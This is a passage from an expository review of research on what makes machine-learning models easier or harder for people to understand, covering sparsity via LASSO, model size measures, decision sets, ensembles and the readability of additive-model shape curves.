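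The third experiment, with 1,000 participants, used another measure, weight of advice. This is how far a person moves their estimate after seeing the prediction, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the prediction. Someone who first says $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The two groups again did not differ significantly.

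Participants would have done better to follow the model, whose average error on the ten ordinary apartments was about $180,000, while theirs was at least $232,000. Their larger error doesn't show that they misunderstood the model, because a person can understand a model completely and still distrust it. Participants with the two-feature model also knew six facts about each apartment that the model left out.

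To test whether people catch mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Because the model adds $350,000 per bathroom, it predicted a price of $1.5 million, which they considered far too high. In the first experiment, the four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its mistaken price than people who could not (p = 0.003). The second experiment also found this difference, but the third, in which people estimated every price before learning that there was a model, did not.

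The researchers suspected that visible weights overloaded people with numbers and kept them from noticing how odd the apartment was. In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-feature model, and some saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Without the warning, people again corrected the model less if they could see its weights. Among people who saw the warning, the researchers found no significant difference between those who could see the weights and those who couldn't.

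They dropped the eight-feature model from this last experiment because the number of features had not seemed to strongly affect catching mistakes, but their statistics are less clear. For the apartment with three bathrooms, the number of features made no significant difference in the first experiment (p = 0.29), a borderline one in the second (p = 0.045) and a clear one in the third (p = 0.001). It is therefore still an open question whether more inputs make mistakes harder to catch.

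### Using few of many features

A model that uses few of the available features is called sparse. Developers can make a linear model sparse by variable selection, for example by adding one feature at a time, always the one that improves accuracy most, and stopping early. Another method, LASSO, starts with all the features but penalizes large weights during training. The computer looks for the weights that minimize

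prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each unit of weight costs the same whether the weight is large or tiny, so a feature that reduces the error too little to cover this cost gets a weight of exactly zero. In the simplest case, when the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, LASSO moves every weight towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. If the amount is 0.5, weights of 3, −1.5 and 0.4 become 2.5, −1 and 0, and the third feature drops out of the model.

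Decision trees select features as they grow. A tree with three splits uses at most three features, even if 1,000 are available, and a reader can ignore the rest. Räz therefore accepts that people may understand a small tree over a large input space, and he says the same of sparse linear models. So a trained model isn't harder to understand just because more features were available. It can be harder to understand if it uses more of them, but the number it uses is tied to its size, since a tree that uses 20 features needs at least 20 splits and a linear model usually needs 20 weights.

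There is some evidence that removing features helps people understand a model. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 25-participant study in which Bansal and colleagues identified removing irrelevant features as one of three ways to improve people's mental models of an AI system.

Using fewer features sometimes makes a model less accurate, though in the New York experiments two features predicted prices about as well as eight. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, on two datasets. For predicting which customers would leave a telephone company, five features did at least as well as all 19. For predicting who smokes, the average of the accuracy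 for smokers and the accuracy for non-smokers was 83% with all 24 features but only about 75% with five. The researchers tuned the settings of only the five-feature forests, so the comparison is rough. But tuning should have helped those forests, so the drop in accuracy on the smoking data is probably real.

A sparse model can also mislead people about the world. Larger apartments tend to have more rooms, so LASSO may keep floor area and drop the number of rooms. A slightly different set of past sales might reverse the choice. The zero weight means that the model ignores the number of rooms, but buyers may still care about it.

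### What the features mean

One objection to counting features is that their meaning matters more than their number. Suppose two models decide whether a handwritten digit is a 7. One is a sparse linear model that uses the darkness of five of the image's 784 pixels. The other uses twelve named visual features, such as whether the digit has a closed loop or a horizontal stroke at the top. Most people would probably find the second model easier to understand, although it uses more than twice as many features.

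A person can calculate the five-pixel model's output by hand and say exactly how it changes if one pixel gets darker. By these tests, she understands its function. But she can't reason about it qualitatively or predict its output by looking at a handwritten 7, because she sees strokes and loops rather than the darkness of individual pixels. The objection therefore shows that we can't rank models' interpretability by their number of features when those features are of different kinds. The number probably still matters when the features are of the same kind, since a model with 60 named visual features would presumably be harder to understand than one with 12.

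The model with named features is easy to understand only if we take those features as given. Someone or something has to find the loops and strokes in the image. If a program does this, the full function from pixels to answer includes that program, which may be much more complicated than a formula that uses five pixels.

Even the number of features depends on how developers encode the data. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg et al. (2026) describe a decision tree that predicts whether customers will leave a company. In the explanation for one customer, her "Two year" contract supports the prediction that she will stay, but the fact that her contract is not "Month-to-month" counts against it. Most readers would regard contract type as one feature, but the explanation treats each category as a separate yes/no feature.

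In their later study of customers and smokers, Rossberg and colleagues varied how understandable the features were but kept their number at five. They first collected about 30 ratings from people of how understandable each feature was. They then trained one forest on the five most informative features and another on the five most understandable of the eight or nine most informative. In the smoking data, this replaced two blood measurements, GTP and serum creatinine, with age and weight. Accuracy barely changed.

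The researchers then turned single predictions into short written explanations. When 59 participants rated these explanations one at a time, the scores for the two forests did not differ significantly. Another 60 participants saw the explanations in pairs and chose the one in each pair that they understood better. They chose the explanation with the more understandable features in 185 of 300 choices about telephone customers and 200 of 300 about smokers. The two forests shared two of their five features in the customer data and three in the smoking data, which may have made the explanations harder to tell apart.

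This supports the objection only modestly, because the study measured whether people felt they understood an explanation of one prediction, not whether they could predict what the model would do. The study also suggests that familiar words are not enough to make a feature understandable. Participants gave "hearing (right)" a comparatively low rating, perhaps because they did not know its units.

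## Is a model harder to understand when it is larger?

The New York experiments changed the number of features and the size of the model together. In a decision tree, size can change while the number of features stays the same. A tree that uses only floor area and distance from the centre may have three leaves or three hundred. Researchers also measure size in several ways, and a model that is small by one measure can be large by another.

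### Ways of counting

The most familiar measure of model size is the number of parameters. For linear models, researchers often count only the non-zero weights. For decision trees, they count the nodes (both questions and leaves) or measure the depth, which is the number of questions on the longest path. For a list of if-then rules, they count the rules or the conditions in each rule.

Two other measures apply to any kind of model. The operation count is the number of steps, such as comparisons and multiplications, needed to compute one prediction. The description length is the number of bits needed to write the model down in an agreed code.

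The two toy models for apartment prices show that these measures can disagree:

| Measure | Linear model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 | 5 |
| Non-zero weights | 2 | – |
| Nodes | – | 5 |
| Depth | – | 2 |
| Rules | – | 3 |
| Operations for one prediction | 4 | 1 or 2 |
| Description length | 60 bits | 107 bits |

The tree's parameters are its two cut-offs and three prices. The description lengths are based on a code that uses 20 bits for each number, one bit for the feature in each question, and one bit to mark each node as a question or a leaf. The linear model has fewer parameters and a shorter description, but the tree needs fewer operations. The gap can widen with larger models. A linear model with 20 features has 21 parameters and needs 40 operations for each prediction, while a full tree of depth 5 has 63 parameters but needs at most five comparisons.

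Different measures can also rank the same two trees differently. Seven questions can form a balanced tree of depth 3 or a chain of depth 7, in which one answer to each question leads to a leaf. Both trees have 15 nodes. If half of the remaining apartments leave the chain at each question, the chain is quicker to use despite being deeper, because an apartment needs about two questions on average, compared with three in the balanced tree.

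Which measure of size matters depends partly on what a person wants to understand. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* quotes two definitions of comprehensibility: the ability to understand the logic behind a prediction, and how well people grasp the whole classifier. Depth matters more than the number of nodes when a person is following one prediction, but every node matters for functional interpretability, which concerns the whole classifier.

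Description length can capture differences that the other measures miss. Rounding a weight from 3,017 to 3,000, for example, leaves the number of parameters unchanged but makes the formula shorter and easier to remember. However, the result depends on the code used to describe the model. A code designed for trees might need a huge tree to express a simple weighted sum such as the majority vote.

### Comparing size within a family

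*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which tests 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, compares size only between models of the same family, because different kinds of model have no common unit of size. For example, the nearest-neighbour method predicts a price by averaging the prices of the most similar past sales. It has no weights or nodes to count, but it needs the whole table of sales. Symbolic regression searches for a formula, which may have only a few terms. Any rule for converting rows in a table into terms in a formula would be arbitrary.

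For linear models, the benchmark counts weights larger than 0.000001 in absolute value. LASSO leaves fewer of these than ordinary linear regression, without a significant loss of accuracy. Adding squares and products of features before applying LASSO produces many more terms but often improves predictions. For trees, the benchmark counts nodes. A method that searches for the best small tree produces much smaller trees than the usual procedure and predicts almost as well, but takes roughly 100 times as long to train.

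Even within a family, two models with the same count may not be equally hard to understand. Floor area and its square each count as one term, although the benchmark paper acknowledges that squares and products make a formula harder to understand. The paper also describes its counts as bounds on the mental effort a model requires, but it doesn't test this on people.

### Counting steps

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested whether the number of operations a model performs predicts how well people can work out its output. They ran each model as a program and recorded its operations. By this measure, the same tree can have different sizes for different inputs. In one of their trees, an input that reached a leaf after five questions took 17 operations, while one that reached a leaf after ten took 32. Each question takes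 three operations: the program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and makes a comparison. The leaf itself adds two.

The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and gave each of them a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model that converts its weighted sum into a probability) and a small neural network. The models used two to five features of artificial data, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. For the logistic regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet that led them through every multiplication and addition. After working out the model's yes/no answer for one input, they had to give its answer for the same input with one feature slightly changed. For this second answer, they could see their earlier calculations but had no worksheet.

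The results below come from the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried. Someone guessing would have a 50% chance of getting each answer right.

| Model | Right on the first input | Right after the change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Slack and colleagues found that people took longer when a model needed more operations. They also write in the abstract that people became less accurate, but their results show a clear decline only for trees. They found no clear trend for logistic regressions or neural networks, but point out that these models covered a narrower range of operation counts and that some participants may not have understood the task.

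The comparison between kinds of model is also hard to interpret. Every neural network needed more operations than any logistic regression, so the networks' lower scores might reflect the number of operations or something else about networks. The researchers' suggestion that people struggle with models of more than 100 operations also remains tentative, because only neural networks were that large.

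The count also gives every operation equal weight, although multiplying 147 by −0.26 takes most people much longer than checking whether 60 is more than 70. The number of steps can therefore be a fair guide to difficulty when we compare trees with each other, because their steps are all alike, but a poor one when we compare trees with formulas.

A more flexible approach is to use data from people to determine which properties of a tree matter. In the experiments in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, people learned to use trees to spot suspected cancer cases. Their comprehension correlated with characteristics of the trees, and the researchers trained a second model to predict comprehension from those characteristics. When they used this model to choose trees for Crohn's disease, people understood the trees better and classified cases more accurately. This is good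 evidence that a tree's form affects understanding, but we can't use a predictor fitted to trees to compare a tree with a formula.

### Recipes and medicines for aliens

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) provides the most detailed evidence on different kinds of size. The experiments used decision sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules. The rules were about aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about food or medicine. One rule recommends dairy or vegetables if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm. Half of the experiments concerned recipes and half medicines, with the same logical structure in both.

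The researchers varied three kinds of complexity. For model size, they used decision sets with 2, 5 or 10 lines and 2 or 5 terms in each output, such as the foods a rule recommends. For cognitive chunks, they introduced 1, 3 or 5 intermediate concepts, each standing for a combination of conditions. For repeated terms, they varied how often the conditions that applied to an alien appeared in the rules, between 2 and 5 times.

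Participants did three tasks. In simulation, they worked out a recommendation from the rules and the facts about an alien. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation was consistent with the rules. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one fact would change the answer to that check. The last task comes close to testing Räz's criterion of predicting the effect of a change in the inputs.

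The researchers recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 150 for each combination of complexity and subject matter. They kept only those who got a full set of practice questions right, and dropped six more who had spent over five minutes on a question. This left 367. Participants were to put accuracy first and speed second. A longer report on the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), gives these estimates of how each change affected the time people took to answer correctly:

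| Change | Range tested | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 2 to 10 | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in each output | 2 to 5 | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more cognitive chunk | 1 to 5 | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Chunks written out instead of named | – | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| One more repetition | 2 to 5 | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

Going from one chunk to five therefore added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9. The effects of chunks were statistically significant for both medicines and recipes, and the effects of repetition were significant for neither. The text describes the effects of lines and output terms as significant only for recipes, but the p-values indicate that they were significant only for medicines. For lines, the p-values are 0.00001 for medicines and 0.003 for recipes, and only the first is still significant after correcting for the number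 of tests.

None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because people took the time they needed to answer correctly. The counterfactual task was harder than simulation. In the experiments on model size, it took 21 seconds longer for medicines and 14 seconds longer for recipes, and people made more mistakes. They probably had to work through the rules for the original facts before judging the change.

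The same group had already found a similar pattern when testing verification alone. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues report that extra lines and new concepts slowed people down much more than repeated terms did.

The separate effects of chunks, length and repetition are more certain than their ranking in that order. The ranking compares different groups of people, recruited one after another, and the researchers wrote only one decision set for each combination of levels, so an awkward set of rules could have distorted a result. The tasks also concern one alien at a time. A person who finds the relevant rule among ten can ignore the other nine, but would have to understand all ten to grasp the whole function. The number of lines therefore probably matters more for functional interpretability than these times suggest.

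### Why counting symbols is not enough

One extra chunk slowed people about as much as five or six extra lines, so two decision sets of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty. This may be partly because participants in these experiments needed every chunk to reach the correct answer, whereas they only had to scan many of the extra lines. Tree depth and node count differ in a similar way, since a longer path to the answer slows a reader more than extra branches that the reader never follows.

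More surprisingly, people were slower when the chunks had names. Narayanan and colleagues give the example of defining "windy" as "coughing or checking the news". The rules can then use "windy" or repeat the full phrase wherever it is needed. The researchers had expected names to help because of an argument the psychologist George Miller made in 1956. He argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory, but that one item can stand for something complex. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

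Names can also shorten a model, but only if people use them often enough. Suppose a chunk combines k conditions and occurs u times in the rules. Written out, it takes k × u words, not counting "and" and "or". With a name, it takes k words for the definition, one for the name being defined and u for its uses, or k + u + 1 in total. The named version is shorter only if

(k − 1) × (u − 1) > 2

If a chunk of two conditions occurs twice, writing it out each time takes four words and using a name takes five. If it occurs four times, writing it out takes eight words and using a name takes seven. In the experiments, each named chunk appeared only twice, so names saved little text, if any.

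Names also added lines, because each definition had its own line, but this can't explain the whole delay. The decision sets had three chunks on average, and at the rates in the table, three extra lines would add only 3 or 4 seconds, compared with the observed 8 to 13. Looking up a definition and returning to the rule probably took time as well.

Familiar names might work better, since participants had known "CIA" for years but had to learn that coughing makes it windy. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Schmid and others in which intermediate concepts that people recognized sometimes helped them simulate a program faster. They also suggest testing whether names become useful once a concept is familiar or occurs more often. A rule that uses the word "hypertension" is simpler for a doctor than one that lists blood pressure readings, because she doesn't have to look the word up.

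Description length still has some use as a measure. Lage and colleagues cite the psychologist Jacob Feldman, who found in 2000 that how hard a concept is to learn correlates with its Boolean complexity, roughly the length of the shortest logical formula for it. But the shortest formula is not always the easiest to work with. For example, replacing repeated phrases with new names may shorten a model but make it slower to use.

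The form of the rules matters too. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju and others in which people described parts of a model's behaviour faster and more accurately with decision sets than with rule lists. In a rule list, a rule applies only if none of the rules above it does, so a reader must check that the first nine don't apply before using the tenth, even when the list and the decision set have the same number of rules.

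### When people prefer the larger model

Some researchers have found that people judge larger models to be more understandable. Lage and colleagues cite Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) and Kulesza and others (2013) as evidence that larger models can be more interpretable. They also cite a 2014 review in which Alex Freitas argued that researchers rely too heavily on size and should also consider other measures. Fürnkranz and co-authors reported in 2020 that people can find longer rules more plausible than shorter ones.

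These findings conflict with the experiments above only if they all measure the same thing. Preferring a model, finding it plausible and being able to simulate it are different, and a person may do one without the others. For example, one rule might classify an apartment as expensive if it has a lift, and another if it has a lift, overlooks a park and was renovated recently. Many people would find the longer rule more plausible because it gives better reasons for a high price, but they would need three checks to apply it instead of one.

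Allahyari and Lavesson asked people how understandable they found various models, but did not test how well they could predict the models' outputs. Participants rated trees as more understandable than rules, and they rated more complex models as less understandable for at least one of the two datasets. This mixed evidence offers little support for a general preference for large models.

The study by Kulesza and others is a more serious challenge because it concerned people's mental models of a system, not just their preferences. The researchers varied the accuracy and completeness of explanations of a recommendation system, and found that completeness helped people form accurate mental models. But lengthening the explanation of a system doesn't make the system larger. If a tree has ten questions and an explanation mentions only three, adding the other seven helps a reader predict the output,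 but this doesn't imply that a tree with ten questions is easier to understand than a tree with three.

People can also trust a detailed explanation too much. In a study by Bussone and others, which Lage and colleagues cite, overly detailed explanations from a medical support system increased trust but led people to rely on the system too heavily. Short explanations, or none, prevented this over-reliance but lowered trust.

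When people had to use the models, their opinions mostly agreed with their performance. In the alien experiments, participants rated each question's difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard) before learning whether their answer was right. Ratings rose by about 0.05 for each extra line and by 0.18 to 0.25 for each extra chunk, so going from two lines to ten added about 0.4. Lage and colleagues point out that participants on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour if they finish sooner, so they may have disliked whatever slowed them down. Still, people who only look at a model seem more likely to prefer larger models than people who have to work with one.

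### Many small models or a few large ones

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, for example by majority vote. It can grow by adding models or by making each one larger, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* shows that these have very different effects on the computation needed to explain its predictions. The paper studies five queries: the four from Barceló and colleagues and the calculation of Shapley values.

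An ensemble of small models can still be hard to explain. If the number of trees can grow without limit, all five queries are hard even when every tree is below a fixed size. But if the number of trees is fixed, a computer can answer four of the five in polynomial time, however large the trees become. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-hard even for a single tree.

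This is because every input ends in one leaf of each tree, and this combination of leaves determines the vote. With k trees of m leaves each, there are at most mᵏ combinations to examine. If the trees have 60 leaves in total, three trees of 20 leaves give at most 20³ = 8,000 combinations, while 20 trees of three leaves give at most 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Many of these may be impossible, since no apartment is both above and below 70 m², but the difference remains large. The paper therefore recommends a few deep trees over many shallow ones.

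The same advice is plausible for people who want to follow a single prediction. If the three large trees are balanced, a person has to answer at most 15 questions in total, compared with up to 40 for the 20 small trees. They also have to keep track of only three votes. However, no experiment described here has compared the two kinds of ensemble, and a reader might find it easier to memorize a small tree than to look over a large one.

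Linear models lose their advantage much sooner. Checking a sufficient reason or finding the minimum change is easy for a single linear model but hard for an ensemble of only two. Suppose one model outputs yes if the weights of the yes features add up to at least 100, and another outputs yes if they add up to at most 100. The ensemble outputs yes only if both models do, so the total must be exactly 100. Finding out whether any combination of features reaches that total is the subset-sum problem, and a computer may have to search through a great many combinations to solve it, even though each model has a simple boundary.

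Neural networks show no such gap, because a computer can quickly rewrite a vote among several networks as one larger network. The number of component models then depends on how we divide the larger network, and is no more fundamental than the number of lines in a decision set.

Like the other complexity results, these describe how hard a model is for a computer to analyze, not how hard it is for a person to understand. A tree with a million leaves counts as a single model in these results, even though no one could read it.

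## How much does nonlinearity in a single variable matter?

Two models can use the same features and have the same number of terms, yet differ in how each feature affects the output. In a linear model of medical risk, an extra year of age adds the same amount at 30 as at 80. Real risk often stays low for decades and then climbs, and a model that follows this pattern must replace the single weight for age with a curve. Räz holds that the less constrained the shapes of these curves are, the harder the model is to understand. Experiments support him for curves that change direction often, but researchers have hardly tested gentler curves.

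### Additive models

Additive models, which put a curve in place of each weight, have the form

f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

Here α is a constant, and each fᵢ is a shape function, the curve that the model assigns to one feature. *Generalized Additive Models* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 1986) introduced a broad class of these models, known as GAMs. A GAM may also transform the sum, for example to turn a risk score into a probability. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A model can also use a straight line for one feature and a free curve for another.

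A reader can study each curve alone because no term contains two features. Suppose the curve for age rises by 8 points between 60 and 70. A patient of 70 scores 8 points more than an otherwise identical patient of 60, whatever their blood pressure. Ten graphs therefore show a whole function of ten features, which nobody could draw as a single surface. Only differences along a curve matter, since adding 5 points to one curve and subtracting 5 from another leaves every prediction unchanged. The only added difficulty compared with a linear model is that the effect of ten more years depends on the starting age.

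Fitting the curves is complicated because features tend to vary together. If older patients also have higher blood pressure, a curve fitted to age alone will include part of the effect of blood pressure. A procedure called backfitting corrects for this. It starts with flat curves. For the first feature, it subtracts the constant and the current contributions of all the other features from each outcome, then fits a smooth curve to what is left. It does the same for each remaining feature in turn, using the newest curves for the others, and repeats the whole round until the curves barely change.

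For example, suppose that risk really rises by 2 points per unit of age and 1 point per unit of blood pressure, that both features have the same spread, and that their correlation is 0.5. For simplicity, let the curves be straight lines and the data free of noise. The first round gives slopes of 2.5 for age and 0.75 for blood pressure, the second gives about 2.13 and 0.94, and the third about 2.03 and 0.98. In *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models*, Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani (1989) showed that backfitting is a version of the Gauss-Seidel method, which solves a set of equations by updating one unknown at a time. They proved that backfitting converges for a class of curve-fitting methods that includes cubic smoothing splines.

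### From a straight line to a free curve

The table shows four shape functions a model might use for the effect of age on a risk score, in points, for patients aged 20 to 90.

| Shape function | Example | What a reader must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.8 points per year | One slope |
| Line with two bends | Flat up to 50, then 1 point per year up to 70, then 2 points per year | Three slopes and two ages |
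| Step function | 0 points up to 50, 10 up to 65, 25 up to 80, then 50 | Four levels and three ages |
| Free smooth curve | A plotted curve | A picture, or enough readings to redraw it |

With the straight line, a reader can calculate the effect of any change in age from a single number. With the bent line, she has to split the change at the bends. For example, going from 65 to 75 adds 5 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 15 points. MARS builds its functions from such bent lines, and Räz considers them easier to understand than the free curves of a typical additive model.

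With a step function, a reader can find a patient's points without arithmetic, but the effect of a change depends on whether it crosses a cut-off, as in a decision tree. According to *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025), developers usually divide continuous features into bins and give each bin its own level. A step function with B levels takes 2B − 1 numbers to write down, so with 100 bins the reader would have to remember 199 numbers. In practice, she treats the steps as a curve.

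A computer typically builds a free curve by adding up simple curves called basis functions. *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (2026) explains that the number of basis functions determines how much curvature the model can express. Their weights mean little to a reader, who instead remembers the curve's general shape and looks up exact values on the graph. If the curve stays flat until about 50 and then climbs more and more steeply, the reader can describe it in the same words as the bent line. A flexible method can also return an almost straight line if that fits the data. We should therefore judge a trained model by the curves it contains, not those its family allows.

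### Measures of curvature and irregularity

Researchers measure one-variable nonlinearity in several ways:

- *Number of linear pieces.* A straight line has one piece and a line with two bends has three. The count doesn't apply to smooth curves, which have no straight pieces to count.
- *Effective degrees of freedom.* For many methods, each fitted value is a weighted sum of the observed outcomes. The effective degrees of freedom are the sum, over all data points, of the weight that each point's own outcome has in its fitted value. A straight-line fit has 2, and a curve that passes through n points at different ages has n.
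- *Squared second derivative.* The second derivative f″ measures how fast the slope changes. The integral ∫ f″(t)² dt is zero for every straight line, however steep, and grows as the curve bends more sharply. Smoothing splines minimize the prediction error plus λ times this integral, so a larger λ gives smoother curves.
- *Monotonicity.* This measure records only whether a curve ever changes direction. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, require monotonicity and smoothness for practical reasons, and they distinguish these practical requirements from interpretability.

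These measures can disagree about which of two curves is simpler. The shallow U given by 0.01 × (age − 55)² falls from about 12 points at age 20 to zero at 55, then rises to about 12 again at 90. Its second derivative is 0.02 everywhere, so the integral of the squared second derivative over those 70 years is 70 × 0.02² = 0.028. A second curve, a smooth step, stays at zero until 60, rises to 12.5 points by 70 and then stays there. If its second derivative is 0.5 for the first five years of the rise and −0.5 for the last five, its integral is 10 × 0.5² = 2.5, about 90 times as large. The U is far simpler by this measure, even though the step is monotone and the U isn't. The two curves have equal effective degrees of freedom if the same smoothing method produced both, with the same λ and patients of the same ages, because the weights don't depend on the outcomes.

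A reader might find the two about equally easy, since she can describe each in one sentence. The squared second derivative, by contrast, quadruples if we double a curve's height without changing its shape, and it grows without limit as a rounded bend approaches a sharp corner. By this measure, the line with two bends, which takes five numbers to describe, is therefore worse than any smooth curve.

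### Reading time, memory and mental effort

In *COGAM* (2020), Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues measured how much effort people need to read the graphs of an additive model. They divided each curve into visual chunks at the points where it changes direction, so a curve with three such points has four chunks. They then looked for models with fewer chunks by dropping weak features, replacing nearly straight curves with single weights and smoothing the remaining curves. They showed each weight as a bar on a chart instead of giving it a separate graph. Simplifying some features could make the curves for others more irregular, because those curves began to fit patterns that the simplified features no longer captured. To counter this, the researchers raised the minimum smoothing parameter λ as they simplified the model.

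The researchers first timed 305 people who studied and memorized the graphs of a model of Boston house prices. The model had 27 versions, each with 4, 8 or 12 features, of which none, some or all were nonlinear. Linear features appeared either as straight lines on graphs or as bars. The estimates imply that an average curve added about twice as much to the logarithm of reading time as a straight line on a graph, and almost three times as much as a bar.

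It is less clear whether irregular curves took longer to read than smooth ones. For a given number of curves, reading time fell as the number of chunks rose. But the number of curves almost determined the number of chunks, so the experiment couldn't reliably separate their effects. The whole statistical model also explained only about a third of the variation in log reading time.

In the main study, each participant saw one of three models of the same house prices: a sparse linear model drawn as bars, a full additive model, or a compromise between them. Of 1,858 people who tried the survey, only the 398 who passed a graph-reading test took part. People who saw the full additive model took the longest to study it and remembered it worst. The other two models did not differ significantly on either measure.

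The researchers then showed people the graphs again and asked them how the price would change if a feature went from one value to another. This time, people with the full additive model made the smallest errors, and people with the linear model made the largest. By Räz's criterion of predicting the effect of a change, people understood the most nonlinear model best.

The way Abdul and colleagues displayed the models may explain this result. To work out the effect of a change, a person can read two heights off a graph and subtract, but the linear model's bars require multiplying the change by a weight. Some participants complained about this arithmetic, and others found negative weights confusing. A fairer test would show the linear model as straight lines on the same kind of graph. The result still shows that people can predict changes when a model uses curves, at least with the graphs in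 front of them.

Across four datasets, additive models were generally more accurate than linear ones and had more chunks, but simpler curves didn't always reduce accuracy. For Boston house prices, the compromise was about as accurate as the full additive model and about as easy to read as the linear one. For house prices in Ames, Iowa, the sparse linear model was slightly more accurate than the full additive model.

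Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, isolated the effect of a curve's shape by showing people single curves without labels or context. They generated 1,120 graphs by fitting three kinds of additive model to 20 real datasets, and chose 144 that varied widely in shape. The 57 participants, who had all passed a test of graph reading, rated the mental effort each graph required from 1 to 9. The researchers compared five properties of the curves and found that the number of "kinks", by which they mean peaks and troughs, predicted the average ratings best:

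effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

This formula gives 1.7 for a curve with no kinks, 2.7 for one kink, 4.4 for six and 7.1 for fifty. Each further kink adds less than the one before. The second adds about 0.56 and the twelfth adds 0.11. The formula explains 86% of the variance in the average ratings of the 144 graphs. It does less well on individual choices. When participants had to say which of two graphs took more effort, the formula matched their answer 75% of the time, contradicted it 16% of the time and gave a tie in the rest.

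Self-reported effort is not the same as understanding, although Kruschel and colleagues also found, in a preliminary analysis, that more people misread values from the graphs that the formula rated as more demanding. A more important limitation for Räz's claim is that the formula counts only changes of direction. If the free curve in the table above always rises, none of the four shape functions changes direction, so they all get the same score of 1.7, including the straight line. The study is therefore good evidence that wavy curves are harder to read than steadily rising ones, but not that a steadily rising curve is harder to read than a straight line.

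More recent work has not settled how much nonlinearity matters. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compared a model in which a feature's effect can depend on other features with an additive model that has pairwise terms. In the study, 25 people answered five warm-up questions about the first model, and 83% of their answers were correct. Both models allow curves and interactions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of nonlinearity.

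### What a jagged curve can reveal

Some researchers value irregular curves because they can expose patterns that a straight line would hide. The best-known case is the pneumonia model that Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The case goes back to a mid-1990s study that compared methods for deciding whether to admit patients to hospital or send them home with antibiotics. According to Caruana's talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, surprising patterns in the data had kept complex models out of use. An additive model with some pairwise terms let people find these patterns and remove them.

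A linear model can express the most famous of these patterns, the lower predicted risk for patients with asthma. Asthma is a yes/no feature, so its shape function has only two values, and a single weight can represent the difference between them. The example shows the benefit of reading each feature's effect separately, which linear models also allow.

Better evidence for curves comes from *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020), which compared methods for fitting additive models on ten datasets. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, where 50% is chance. On data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, logistic regression reached 83.7%, while an additive model built from small decision trees reached 85.3%, slightly more than a random forest. On data from 24,508 intensive-care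 patients, the gap was larger, with 79.3% for logistic regression and 83.4% for the additive model.

The intensive-care model also showed a sharp drop in risk at a PF ratio of exactly 332. This ratio measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Hospitals usually don't measure it in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The drop therefore came from low-risk patients whose ratio hadn't been measured. A smooth spline couldn't follow such a sudden drop, so its curve was distorted between 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk of patients in that range.

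This advantage concerns the data and the world, so it is compatible with Räz's claim. A reader learns more about the patients from the jagged curve, but she also needs to know more about the function before she can predict the model's output. For example, she has to remember the jump at 332 even after she knows where it came from.

### Different methods, different curves

The irregularities in a curve can also come from the fitting method. Chang and colleagues found that four kinds of additive model had almost the same average accuracy, with AUCs between 86.4% and 86.6%, but often produced different curves from the same data. In models of whether 6,172 defendants in Florida would reoffend, length of stay had no effect on the predicted risk when the fitting method penalized jumps, but the risk rose strongly with length of stay when the curves were splines. The AUCs were 74.2% and 74.3%, so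 accuracy gave no reason to prefer either curve.

In the intensive-care data, the tree-based method's risk curve for blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues suggest that doctors probably treat patients more aggressively above such thresholds, which lowers their risk. But they also ran a test that kept the patients' real features and generated new outcomes from models they had chosen, so they knew the true curves. Even when the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, tree-based methods produced an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175. The treatment explanation may still be right, but the dips alone are weak evidence for it.

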